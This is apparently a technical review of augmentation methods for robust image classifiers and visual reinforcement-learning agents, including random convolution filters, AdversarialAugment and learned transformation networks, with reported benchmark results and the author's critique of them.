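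Lee and colleagues passed the agent's view through a random filter during training, with new weights at each iteration. The success rate on new backgrounds rose to 76.7%, compared with 43.1% for randomly changing brightness, contrast and saturation. They also penalized differences between the agent's internal features for the clean and filtered views, which raised the rate to 78.1%. After training, the agent views each scene through ten random filters and averages the resulting decisions.

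The larger experiment used 500 training levels and 1,000 test levels with unfamiliar backgrounds, floors, characters and obstacles. The success rate was 58.7% with the random filter and 39.8% with an augmentation that covers parts of the view with coloured boxes. In a three-dimensional maze, agents trained in one visual style scored 55.4 points in new styles without the filter and 358.2 with it. An ordinary agent trained in 16 styles scored 218.3. These are averages over three training runs.

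Lee and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on photographs of bright dogs and dark cats, then tested it on photographs of dark dogs and bright cats. With standard training, it got 40.3% of the test photographs right, which is worse than guessing, so it had evidently learned to rely on brightness. Converting the pictures to grey raised its accuracy to 70.9%, and random filters raised it to 84.4%.

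Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the same mechanism would make their method fail if an agent had to collect some objects and avoid others that differed only in colour. An agent should still be able to match a coloured key to a door of the same colour, because the filter changes both in the same way. Lee and colleagues also found that the deeper they placed the random layer in the agent's network, the worse the agent performed in unfamiliar levels.

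Later papers differ on how much the random filter contributes. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Mixture Regularization*, argue that it adds limited variety because it changes the view only locally. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that random filters worked better when colours changed, while blending in unrelated photographs worked better when moving video replaced the background. *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2026) uses both, choosing one at random for each batch.

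*VIGOR* (2026) attributes its agents' success to the consistency objective rather than the augmentation. The agents did well with each of three augmentations: random filters, blended photographs, and the removal of bands of spatial frequencies. But they all had some augmentation, so the result shows only that the choice among the three mattered little. In Lee and colleagues' experiment on one CoinRun level, the filter alone accounted for 42.1 points of the improvement and the consistency penalty for 1.4.

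### RandConv for image classifiers

RandConv draws a filter width at random and then fills the filter with normally distributed weights with mean 0 and variance $1/(3k^2)$. Wider filters get smaller weights because they add up more pixels, so the output keeps roughly the same range of values at every width. In the blended version, the classifier trains on

$$\alpha I + (1-\alpha)(I * \Theta)$$

where $I$ is the original picture, $I*\Theta$ is the filtered one and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The optional consistency penalty compares the classifier's predictions for three random versions of the same picture. Up to a constant factor, it is the Jensen-Shannon divergence that AugMix uses.

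Xu and colleagues first trained a small network on 10,000 greyscale handwritten digits from MNIST and tested it on four other sets of digits, including house numbers photographed from the street. Average accuracy over five runs rose from 53.5% to 72.9% with blending and the consistency penalty. Most of the gain came from recolouring, since filters one pixel wide, applied to half the pictures and without the penalty, reached 70.6%. Ordinary changes to brightness, contrast and saturation reached 57.0%, perhaps because they do little to a greyscale digit.

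The next test used PACS, a collection of photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes. Xu and colleagues took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on three of the four styles and tested it on the fourth. With blended filters, accuracy on sketches rose from 55.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy on photographs hardly changed. Adding the consistency penalty raised accuracy on sketches to 72.0% but lowered accuracy on photographs from 86.6% to 81.8%. The penalty pushes the classifier to ignore texture, and texture is useful for recognising photographs.

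The trade-off was larger on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with the penalty and tested it on ImageNet-R. I converted their accuracies to error rates.

| Training | Error on photographs | Error on ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.9% | 66.9% | 55.1 |
| RandConv without blending | 16.3% | 62.6% | 46.3 |
| RandConv with blending | 27.3% | 64.3% | 37.0 |

The blended version has by far the smallest gap, but mainly because it made more than twice as many mistakes on photographs. This is surprising, since Xu and colleagues introduced blending to protect accuracy on familiar pictures. Noise2Net reduced the error on renditions by 6.3 points and did slightly better on photographs too. However, it used a larger classifier, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

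RandConv helped more with ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of drawings of ImageNet's classes. It raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 20.2% to 30.7% with blending. Without blending, it raised AlexNet's from 10.3% to 18.1%, about the same as the 17.6% AlexNet reached after training on photographs repainted in artistic styles. RandConv needs only random numbers, not the collection of paintings and trained style-transfer network that repainting requires.

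Adding a random filter to DeepAugment can improve results further. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, trained a network to estimate a satellite's orientation from computer-generated pictures, then tested it on photographs of a physical model. With style changes and DeepAugment's CAE distortions, the average error was 5.66 degrees under diffuse light and 10.30 degrees under a lamp imitating the sun. Adding RandConv reduced these errors to 4.68 and 8.50 degrees, averaged over three training runs, but made no difference on 25 pictures taken in space.

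### Repeating a small filter

Choi and colleagues found that RandConv's accuracy on unfamiliar digits dropped sharply as its filters grew. In a large random filter, a pixel at the edge has as much weight, on average, as the one in the centre, so each new pixel is a random mixture of a wide neighbourhood. The resulting artificial patterns can cover the object.

Applying a small filter several times covers the same area as one large filter but gives more weight to the centre. For example, a filter three pixels wide, applied twice to a row, covers five pixels. There is one route to the result from each outermost pixel, two from each of their inner neighbours and three from the central pixel. Ten applications cover 21 pixels, and most routes still start near the centre. To test this explanation, Choi and colleagues took RandConv's large filters and reduced the weights towards the edges. Accuracy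 then fell less as the filters grew.

Stacking random layers can still destroy the object if each layer has different weights, because each adds an unrelated distortion. Reusing the same weights gradually strengthens a single distortion. Choi and colleagues compared the two methods on the digit task and on PACS, this time training on one style and testing on the other three. The scores are accuracies averaged over eight runs.

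| Training | Digits | PACS |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| RandConv | 74.8% | 67.5% |
| Small filter repeated, different weights | 74.7% | 66.5% |
| Small filter repeated, same weights | 78.3% | 68.4% |
| Full Pro-RandConv | 81.4% | 68.9% |

The full method also shifts the positions from which the filter reads pixels, which bends the texture slightly, and it changes the contrast at random after each application. It resets the range of pixel values each time, because otherwise the values can drift until large areas are pure black or white. On PACS styles that the classifier had trained on, RandConv lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 92.8%, while Pro-RandConv left it at 95.5%.

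Pro-RandConv's advantage over handcrafted augmentation depends heavily on the task. RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen standard operations such as rotations and colour changes, reached 66.4% on the digits, 15 points below Pro-RandConv. On PACS it reached 68.3%, only 0.6 points below.

Using different weights in each layer can still work if something else limits the distortion. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025), which is about outlining organs and other structures in medical scans, uses four random layers with filters one or three pixels wide. It draws new weights for every scan, blends the network's output with the original scan in random proportions, and rescales the blend to the original's overall strength.

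In *Dealing with the Evil Twins*, Cho and Chunara (2025) show that training on varied random augmentations can cause problems because some of them conflict, so learning from one distorts the features the classifier learned from another. They see this as one reason random augmentation, which takes little compute, often helps less than distortions chosen to be difficult for the classifier.

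## Searching for the distortion that most confuses the classifier: AdversarialAugment

DeepAugment and the random filters choose distortions without using the classifier, so a distortion that the classifier learned to handle early in training is as likely to appear at the end as at the start. For each picture, AdversarialAugment (AdA) instead searches for a small change to the distortion network's weights that makes the current classifier's prediction much worse.

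### The objective

Calian and colleagues train the classifier to solve

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_{2,\phi}\le\nu} \tilde{L}\big(f_\theta(c_{\phi+\delta}(x)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $x$, $y$ | A training picture and its correct label |
| $\mathcal{D}$ | The training set; $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it |
| $f_\theta$ | The classifier, with weights $\theta$ |
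| $c_\phi$ | The distortion network, with its original weights $\phi$ |
| $\delta$ | The change to the distortion network's weights |
| $\lVert\delta\rVert_{2,\phi}$ | The size of that change relative to the original weights |
| $\nu$ | The perturbation radius, the largest relative change allowed |
| $\tilde{L}$ | The loss, which grows as the prediction gets worse |

The distortion network with altered weights, $c_{\phi+\delta}$, produces a distorted copy of the picture, and the loss measures how badly the classifier predicts the copy's label. The rest works as in the pixel-level adversarial training described earlier, except that $\delta$ is added to the distortion network's weights instead of the picture's pixels.

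The aim is to reduce the number of wrong labels, but a count of mistakes can't guide the search, because it stays at zero until the prediction changes. AdA instead uses the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the correct label. If that probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the loss rises from 0.11 to 0.69, even if the predicted label is still right. At a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30.

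### How far the weights may move

The relative norm in the formula is

$$\|\delta\|_{2,\phi} = \max_{i}\; \frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}$$

where $\phi_i$ holds the weights of layer $i$ and $\delta_i$ the changes to them. The ordinary norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of the squares. The relative norm is the largest ratio, over all layers, of the norm of the change to the norm of the weights.

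Suppose one layer has weights of norm 20 and a change of norm 0.2, while another has weights of norm 5 and a change of norm 0.1. The ratios are 1% and 2%, so the relative norm is 0.02. With $\nu = 0.015$, the combined change is too large because of the second layer, even though that layer's change is smaller in absolute terms. The limit applies to each layer separately, so a smaller change in one layer does not allow a larger change in another.

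At $\nu = 1$, the search could set $\delta_i = -\phi_i$ and cancel a layer's weights. Calian and colleagues point out that a simple network would then return a blank output for every picture. On CIFAR-10, they usually set $\nu$ to 0.015, which limits the perturbation to 1.5% of each layer's weight norm.

This limit allows only a small change to any single layer. The sharpening filter from the four-pixel example, (−0.25, 0.5, −0.25), has a norm of 0.61, so the change to it can have a norm of at most 0.0092. That could move the second pixel by at most 0.48, compared with an edge height of 40. AdA can still produce visible distortions because EDSR has 36 convolutional layers, most with tens of thousands of weights, and the search can find changes that reinforce each other from layer to layer.

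### One training step

In plain language, the algorithm is:

```
for each training image:
    give every layer a random weight change within its limit
    repeat M times:
        distort the image with the changed weights
        compute the classifier's loss on the distorted image
        move the weight changes one step in a direction
            that raises the loss
        shrink the change in any layer that exceeds its limit
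    distort the image with the final weight changes
    if the result is too unlike the original, blend the two
    update the classifier on the result
```

For each layer, the program sets the random start by drawing a length between zero and the layer's limit, then a random direction. Because the starting points differ, the same picture can get different distortions in different epochs.

To find a direction that raises the loss, the program computes the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny increase in each weight. It then keeps only the signs:

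$$\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta_c\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\tilde{L}\big)$$

Every weight changes by the same amount, the step size $\eta_c$, increasing if that raises the loss and decreasing otherwise. The classifier's weights stay fixed during the search. Calian and colleagues also tried three other ways of using the gradient, including the Adam optimiser, but signed steps gave the best results.

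After each step, the program checks the change to each layer's weights and scales it down only if it exceeds that layer's limit. For a layer whose weights have norm 20, the change may have a norm of at most 0.015 × 20 = 0.3. If the change has a norm of 0.5 after a step, the program multiplies the whole change by 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. This correction, called projection, reduces the norm to 0.3 and preserves the direction of the change.

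Projection is harder when the limit applies to the picture. Calian and colleagues contrast AdA with perceptual adversarial training, which changes pixels directly and limits the change using a neural network's estimate of how different two pictures look. Perceptual adversarial training has to test a series of smaller changes to bring a picture back within that limit.

AdA's steps are probably much longer than the one in this example. The step size is a quarter of the median limit over all groups of weights, so with a median of 0.3 each weight moves by 0.075. A typical EDSR layer has 36,864 weights. Moving all of them by 0.075 gives a step with a norm of 0.075 × √36,864 = 14.4, which is 48 times a limit of 0.3. If the code follows the published algorithm, projection shrinks such a step to about a fiftieth of its length. The projected change points almost entirely in the direction of the latest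 gradient signs, so each step largely replaces the previous change instead of refining it.

The program runs a separate search for every picture, so a batch of 1,024 pictures has 1,024 different sets of altered weights. This gives more variety than DeepAugment, where about 20 successive pictures share a set, but it takes more computation and memory.

### Updating the classifier on the worst case

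The last line of the algorithm treats the distorted picture as an ordinary training example. It is not obvious that this lowers the worst-case loss, because the most harmful distortion depends on the classifier and may change after the update.

A case with only two possible distortions shows why the update usually works. Suppose their losses are 2.0 and 1.5. The worst-case loss is the first loss, 2.0, and the two remain equal after a small update to the classifier, as long as the first distortion is still the more harmful. The worst-case loss therefore has the same gradient as the loss on the first distorted picture.

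Danskin's theorem, from optimisation, extends this to a continuous range of changes. Mądry and colleagues used it to justify the same update for pixel-level attacks and found that the adversarial loss fell consistently during training. The theorem requires the loss to be continuously differentiable and the worst case to be exact. AdA's short search finds only an approximate worst case, so an individual update may not lower the worst-case loss.

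In AdA's published algorithm, the classifier trains only on distorted copies of the photographs, whereas a third of DeepAugment's training set is clean photographs. Any flaw that AdA's distortion network adds to all its outputs therefore affects all of the classifier's training.

### The safeguard against ruined pictures

The limit on the weights does not guarantee a recognisable picture. Because the search favours whatever raises the loss most, it is drawn to distortions that remove the object altogether. AdA therefore checks each result with the structural similarity index (SSIM). For small patches $a$ and $b$ of the two pictures,

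$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is a patch's mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two patches. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by numbers close to zero. Calian and colleagues use patches of 11 by 11 pixels and give more weight to pixels near the centre.

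Identical patches score 1. If the second patch has the same mean brightness but half the contrast, the score is about 0.8. If light and dark are reversed around the same mean, the score is about −1.

The safeguard limits the SSIM distance between a picture and its distorted copy to 0.3 for CIFAR-10 and 0.7 for ImageNet. A larger distance means the pictures are less alike, so ImageNet has the looser limit. If distance is defined in the usual way, as 1 minus similarity, a CIFAR-10 copy must have a similarity of at least 0.7 and an ImageNet copy one of at least 0.3.

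When a distorted picture $\hat{x}$ exceeds the threshold $t$, the program blends it with the original:

$$x_\gamma = (1-\gamma)\,x + \gamma\,\hat{x}$$

The picture is the original at $\gamma = 0$ and fully distorted at $\gamma = 1$. The program computes the SSIM distance at nine equally spaced values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. It then fits a quadratic curve to these distances and solves for the values of $\gamma$ where the curve crosses the threshold $t$. It moves any solution below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1, then keeps the largest, which gives the strongest distortion within the threshold.

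Suppose the fitted curve is $0.5\gamma^2 + 0.1\gamma$. The fully distorted picture then has a distance of 0.6, twice the CIFAR-10 threshold. Setting the curve equal to 0.3 gives solutions of about 0.68 and −0.88. The program moves the negative solution to 0 and keeps 0.68, so the final picture is 32% original and 68% distorted.

A graphics processor can evaluate all nine blends at once, without running the distortion network again. The result is approximate because a quadratic may not fit the nine distances well, so some pictures will slightly exceed the threshold and others will be milder than necessary. A blended picture may also be easier to classify than the one the search found, because it includes some of the original.

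SSIM has no information about labels, so the safeguard catches ruined pictures better than it catches wrong labels.

### Distortion networks and settings

Besides DeepAugment's EDSR and CAE, Calian and colleagues tested AdA with two networks that they trained themselves, once on CIFAR-10 and once on ImageNet.

| Distortion network | Original task | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| EDSR | Enlarging pictures | 1,369,859 |
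| CAE | Compressing and rebuilding pictures | 2,241,859 |
| VQ-VAE | Rebuilding pictures from a code with a fixed vocabulary | 762,053 |
| U-Net | Filling in missing pixels | 58,627 |

CAE's design comes from *Lossy Image Compression with Compressive Autoencoders* (Theis, Shi and colleagues, 2017), which showed that such networks can compete with JPEG 2000, a standard compression format. VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder) also compresses the picture. It encodes the picture as a grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the closest entry in a learned codebook, and decodes the result. Calian and colleagues trained U-Net to restore pixels that they had blanked out at random, between 2% and 35% of each picture.

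When AdA uses several networks, each distorts an equal share of the pictures in a batch. Calian and colleagues also suggest a single-layer network that rotates, shifts or stretches the whole picture. AdA could search over that layer's settings directly.

ImageNet pictures need more computation, so Calian and colleagues ran fewer search steps on them and made each step longer to compensate.

| Setting | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
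|---|---|---|
| Picture size during training | 32 × 32 | 128 × 128 |
| Search steps per picture | 10 | 3 |
| Step size, as a share of the median limit | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| SSIM distance threshold | 0.3 | 0.7 |

When combined with other augmentations, AdA runs after DeepAugment and the usual crops and flips, and before AugMix. If the program draws a DeepAugment picture, AdA's safeguard measures the distance from that picture, so the total distortion of the original photograph can exceed the threshold. Because AugMix alters the picture after AdA's search has finished, the classifier may also train on a version that is no longer especially hard to classify.

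Training against an adversarial image-to-image network also works outside classification. *AND* (adversarial neural degradation) trains one network to restore and enlarge poor-quality pictures alongside a second network that degrades pictures. The goal is again to handle kinds of damage that were absent from training.

### How many search steps are enough

Calian and colleagues trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 with different numbers of search steps, making the steps larger when there were fewer. They used EDSR as the only distortion network. With zero steps, each picture gets only the random starting change.

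| Search steps | Error on clean pictures | mCE on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.99% | 28.35% |
| 2 | 7.87% | 17.91% |
| 4 | 6.99% | 14.91% |
| 6 | 6.83% | 15.94% |
| 8 | 6.80% | 15.66% |
| 10 | 6.63% | 15.47% |

Random changes barely improved on standard training, which scored 29.37%. The first two search steps cut the error by more than ten points, and the next two cut it by another three. Further steps did not reduce the error on corrupted pictures, although the error on clean pictures kept falling slightly. Four steps would have given a better mCE than the default of ten, with less than half the searching.

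The best number of steps also depends on the corruption. The error on Gaussian noise was lowest with two steps, at 21.5%, and rose to 27.3% with ten. On pixelated pictures, the error fell from 14.0% to 9.4% between two and ten steps.

Calian and colleagues conclude that random weight changes are not enough and that the most robust classifiers appear to need the search. This conclusion applies to random changes within the same small radius as the search. To a first approximation, a random change in a layer with 36,864 weights raises or lowers the loss by only about 1/192 as much as the most harmful change of the same norm, because most of its effects cancel out. The random start also uses only half of the allowed norm on average. The zero-step classifier therefore trained on pictures with very little distortion.

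Random distortions can work well when they are stronger. DeepAugment negates whole filters and scrambles activations, and it scored 11.94% on the same test in the same experiments. A fairer test of the search would compare it with random weight changes large enough to lower the SSIM by the same amount.

*Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations* (2022) reports instead that, for handcrafted operations such as rotations and colour changes, choosing at random remained competitive with an optimal adversarial choice. The paper suggests that an earlier adversarial method owed its success to the randomness in the network that picked its operations. The results probably differ because a short list of strong operations contains many useful distortions, so they are easy to find at random. In a network with more than a million weights, few small random changes have much effect.

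### Choosing the perturbation radius

If the radius $\nu$ is too small, AdA barely changes the picture. With EDSR and a radius of 0.0075, most of the distorted CIFAR-10 pictures had an SSIM close to 0.99. Calian and colleagues chose 0.015 because the scores varied more while the average stayed high, which suggested that the distortions were more varied but left the objects intact.

If $\nu$ is too large, the search can erase the object or make it look like another class. This is a bigger problem for an adversarial method than for a random one, because the search favors pictures with a high loss, including ruined ones, while a random draw ruins a picture only occasionally. The safeguard limits the damage, but if it is triggered for most pictures, the training set fills up with faded blends at the same SSIM distance.

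Calian and colleagues varied the radius for their best CIFAR-10 combination, which used AdA with EDSR, DeepAugment and AugMix.

| Perturbation radius $\nu$ | mCE on CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|
| 0.0075 | 7.99% |
| 0.01125 | 8.41% |
| 0.015 | 7.83% |
| 0.01875 | 8.06% |
| 0.0225 | 8.10% |

The scores differ by only 0.58 points over a threefold range of radii, and Calian and colleagues conclude that the radius has little effect within that range. The differences also follow no clear pattern, since the smallest radius has the second-best score and the next smallest has the worst. This looks more like variation between training runs than an effect of $\nu$.

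DeepAugment and AugMix without AdA also scored 7.99% in this set-up, so they may have provided most of the robustness at every radius and hidden AdA's sensitivity to the radius. The experiment shows that the radius needs little tuning in this combination, but not how much it matters when AdA is the only source of distortions or when the distortion network is not EDSR.

### Why two of the networks fail on small pictures

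The perturbation radius $\nu$ limits how far the distortion network can depart from its normal behaviour, which for EDSR is to copy the image faithfully. CAE and VQ-VAE compress the image into a compact code that loses detail even with the original weights ($\nu = 0$), so no choice of $\nu$ can remove the resulting blur. *Convolutional Autoencoders for Lossy Light Field Compression* (2020) lists blur, colour distortion and checkerboard patterns among the results of making such a code too small.

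Blur damages small pictures more because they contain less detail. A dog's eye that is four pixels wide in a 128-pixel ImageNet picture would be one pixel wide in a 32-pixel version. Merging neighbouring pixels wipes out the eye in the smaller picture but only softens it in the larger one. Calian and colleagues found that CAE distorted CIFAR-10 pictures severely even at very small radii. The safeguard helps only with the worst cases, because a moderately blurred picture can still have a similarity above 0.7.

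Results for individual corruptions fit this explanation. The table gives error rates on CIFAR-10-C for classifiers trained with AdA and one distortion network, without other special augmentations.

| Training | Brightness | Gaussian noise | Fog | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10.1% | 49.8% | 17.0% | 29.37% |
| AdA with EDSR | 7.0% | 27.3% | 11.8% | 15.47% |
| AdA with VQ-VAE | 22.6% | 25.1% | 37.1% | 26.77% |
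| AdA with CAE | 25.9% | 26.5% | 40.9% | 29.15% |

Changes in brightness leave fine detail mostly intact, and classifiers with standard training handle them well. The classifiers trained through CAE and VQ-VAE made more than twice as many mistakes on these images, probably because they had never learned to use fine detail. They did much better than the standard classifiers on Gaussian noise, which corrupts fine detail, because they relied on it less.

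Larger pictures solved the problem for VQ-VAE but not for CAE. On ImageNet at 128 pixels, AdA with VQ-VAE lowered the mCE from 82.40 to 78.26, while AdA with CAE raised it to 86.44. When CAE was the only distortion network, it improved the ImageNet score only in combination with both DeepAugment and AugMix.

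## Training a network to produce the distortions

AdA can only make distortions close to what its distortion network already does. Other methods train the network itself, either to make pictures hard for the classifier or to imitate a particular change, such as snowfall, from example pictures.

### Adversarially learned transformations

*Improving Diversity with Adversarially Learned Transformations for Domain Generalization* (Gokhale, Anirudh and colleagues, 2023) presents adversarially learned transformations (ALT), a method for single-source domain generalization. In this setting, a classifier trains on one style of picture and must then recognise the same classes in other styles.

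The transforming network is small, with four convolutional layers and filters three pixels wide. For each batch of pictures, the program:

1. gives the network new random weights
2. runs the batch through it and changes its weights to raise the classifier's loss, ten times over
3. in two of the three versions of ALT, also makes a copy of each picture with RandConv or AugMix
4. updates the classifier, with a penalty if its predictions for the original and altered pictures disagree.

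The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. The search in step 2 also subtracts the picture's total variation (the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels) from its objective, to discourage distortions that cover the picture with noise.

The weights are new for each batch, so the network cannot converge on one distortion. But all the pictures in a batch share the same transforming network, whereas AdA runs a separate search for each picture.

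The table gives results on PACS, the collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each row shows a ResNet-18's average accuracy over five runs on the three styles it was not trained on.

| Training style | RandConv | AugMix | ALT alone | ALT with RandConv | ALT with AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49.8% | 46.2% | 54.3% | 55.2% | 55.1% |
| Paintings | 69.6% | 71.5% | 74.1% | 74.5% | 75.7% |
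| Cartoons | 67.9% | 74.7% | 76.0% | 75.5% | 77.4% |
| Sketches | 54.1% | 47.7% | 50.0% | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| Average | 60.3% | 60.0% | 63.6% | 64.3% | 64.7% |

ALT did better than both handcrafted and random distortions except when the classifier was trained on sketches. In that case RandConv did better, almost entirely because it scored 52.2% on paintings, while ALT with RandConv scored 41.8%.

The gains were smaller on Office-Home, a collection of everyday objects in four styles. Average accuracy was 58.4% with AugMix alone and 59.4% with ALT and AugMix together. The improvement came from tests on clip art, where accuracy rose from 47.6% to 53.3% for classifiers trained on ordinary photographs and from 42.6% to 47.6% for those trained on product pictures.

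### Why an unconstrained search produces blank pictures

A search for the highest loss can easily destroy the picture. Suppose there are ten equally common classes and the transforming network turns every picture black. The classifier can do no better than give each class a probability of 10%, for a loss of 2.30. Training can lower the loss on strange but recognisable pictures, but not on black pictures or pure noise. A search that keeps raising the loss therefore tends to produce unrecognisable pictures.

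ALT's total-variation term does not prevent this, because an all-black picture has a total variation of zero. ALT's main protection is probably that the transforming network gets only ten steps before starting again.

Suzuki, in *TeachAugment*, adds a second classifier, called the teacher, to keep the pictures recognisable. The objective is

$$\max_{\phi}\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(a_\phi(x))\big) - L\big(f_{\hat\theta}(a_\phi(x))\big)\Big]$$

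where $a_\phi$ is the transforming network, $f_\theta$ the classifier in training and $f_{\hat\theta}$ the teacher. The transforming network's training raises the classifier's loss but lowers the teacher's. If a black picture gives both a loss of 2.30, the difference is zero. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and the classifier gives it 0.3, the losses are 0.22 and 1.20, and the difference is 0.98. The recognisable picture therefore scores higher.

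The teacher's weights are a running average of the classifier's weights during training. Suzuki also tried fixed, pretrained teachers. On CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, the error was 20.3% with the running average, 21.3% with a pretrained teacher of the same design, and 21.6% with a larger pretrained teacher. Suzuki suggests that the transforming network may overfit to a teacher that never changes.

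To test the objective separately, Suzuki kept the transforming network and training schedule the same and changed only what the search maximised. The table gives error rates on undamaged pictures.

| Search objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No search, standard augmentation | 3.1% | 18.4% |
| Raise the classifier's loss | 3.6% | 19.4% |
| Raise it up to a changing limit | 2.9% | 17.5% |
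| Raise it while lowering the teacher's loss | 2.5% | 16.8% |

Without a limit or a teacher, the adversarial search was worse than no search. A teacher alone is not enough if the transforming network can make any change. TeachAugment's network can only rescale and shift colours within fixed ranges and apply moderate geometric changes, such as rotations. When Suzuki replaced it with networks from OnlineAugment, an earlier method that regularises its networks instead of limiting their range, the CIFAR-10 error rose to 16.7% even with the teacher.

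These experiments do not show whether the teacher makes a classifier more robust to corruptions or renditions. TeachAugment also takes about three times as long as ordinary training.

### Measuring difference in the classifier's features

Other methods train the transforming network to change the classifier's internal features, with additional terms to preserve the object. *Learning to Diversify for Single Domain Generalization* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) minimises an estimate of the mutual information between the features of the original and altered pictures, which is how much one set of features reveals about the other. A second term keeps the average features of each class close to those of the originals, to avoid meaningless pictures. The network's filters are random and change at every iteration, while training adjusts how it shifts and scales the filtered signal.

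Li, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Progressive Domain Expansion Network for Single Domain Generalization*, train several transforming networks in turn. After training each one, they add its pictures to the training set and retrain the classifier, then train the next network against the improved classifier. Each network learns to change the classifier's features while producing pictures that the classifier still labels correctly and that another network can turn back into the originals. The method can also use a transforming network that changes an object's geometry, which EDSR and CAE do poorly.

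ALT, Learning to Diversify and Progressive Domain Expansion perform about equally well on the handwritten-digit test that Xu and colleagues used for RandConv. Average accuracy was 74.1% for ALT with RandConv, 74.5% for Learning to Diversify and 74.8% for Progressive Domain Expansion. Choi and colleagues' repeated random filter reached 81.4% without training a network to transform the images. The classifiers and training schedules may differ, but good results on digits don't require training such a network.

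### Learning a change from examples

A network can learn to imitate an expected change when examples of it are available. *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, Hassani and Pappas, 2020) trains one on two collections of pictures, such as traffic signs in clear weather and traffic signs in snow. The pictures need no labels, and the two collections can show different signs.

Robey and colleagues train MUNIT, an image-translation system that separates a picture's content from its conditions, such as snow. The resulting generator, $G(x,\delta)$, takes a clean picture $x$ and a short code $\delta$, usually two or eight numbers between −1 and 1. In a picture of a road sign, changing the code can turn light snow into a blizzard without changing the sign.

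A generator can improve a classifier's accuracy on datasets and distortion strengths that the generator didn't learn from. One that learned brightness changes from German traffic signs raised accuracy on dark pictures in CURE-TSR, another traffic-sign collection, from 47.6% to 73.0%. In another experiment, generators learned from mild weather effects, at level 2 of 5, and the classifiers were tested on stronger ones. In the heaviest haze, accuracy was 70.1%, compared with 47.5% for a classifier trained directly on labelled pictures of the mild haze.

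The generator has to be good enough to preserve the object. Robey and colleagues saved copies of one generator at several points in its training. The copy saved after 10 updates produced noise, and the classifier gained almost nothing from training on it. Copies with more training, up to 4,000 updates, led to more robust classifiers.

In an ImageNet experiment, Robey and colleagues trained the generators to produce corruptions using images from ten classes, then trained and tested the classifiers on 50 other classes. Accuracy rose from 16.3% to 36.0% on frost and from 8.7% to 24.6% on fog. The comparison with AugMix is less reliable. AugMix scored 1.1% on snow, 0.7% on contrast and 0.6% on brightness, all below the 2% expected from guessing among 50 classes, which suggests a fault in the training or testing. On fog, AugMix scored well above chance and beat the generator, 29.1% to 24.6%.

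Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, use matched pairs, each with a clean picture and a changed version of the same picture. They train a conditional variational autoencoder, which learns to recreate the change from the clean picture and a code $z$. The possible changes to a picture are then

$$S(x)=\{g(z,x) : \lVert z\rVert\le\epsilon\}$$

where $g$ is the generator and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the code. This works like the bound in pixel-level adversarial training, but it applies to the code, so a small change in $z$ can alter every pixel.

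Wong and Kolter define two properties this set should have. It should contain a close match for each real changed picture, so that a worst-case search covers the real changes. It should also assign a high probability to real changes, so that random draws produce useful training pictures. They prove bounds on how well an autoencoder satisfies both properties, based on its training loss.

### Random and worst-case codes

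With a trained generator, the program still has to choose a code for each training picture. Robey and colleagues tested three ways to do this:

- Model-based data augmentation (MDA) uses random codes.
- Model-based robust training (MRT) draws several random codes and keeps those with the highest loss.
- Model-based adversarial training (MAT) follows the gradient to find codes that raise the loss.

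They tested these methods on house numbers (SVHN), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and CURE-TSR. The table gives accuracy under the changed conditions.

| Change | Standard training | MDA | MRT | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, brightness | 30.5% | 69.5% | 70.9% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, contrast | 55.9% | 74.1% | 74.3% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, brightness | 40.3% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, contrast | 44.5% | 69.4% | 68.4% | 55.1% |
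| CURE-TSR, snow | 52.0% | 74.5% | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| CURE-TSR, haze | 57.2% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 74.6% |
| CURE-TSR, rain | 62.6% | 73.7% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

Robey and colleagues conclude that random sampling, with or without selection, generally works better than gradient search. These results are more mixed than that conclusion suggests, since MAT is best in three of the seven rows, though its lead on rain is only 0.1 points.

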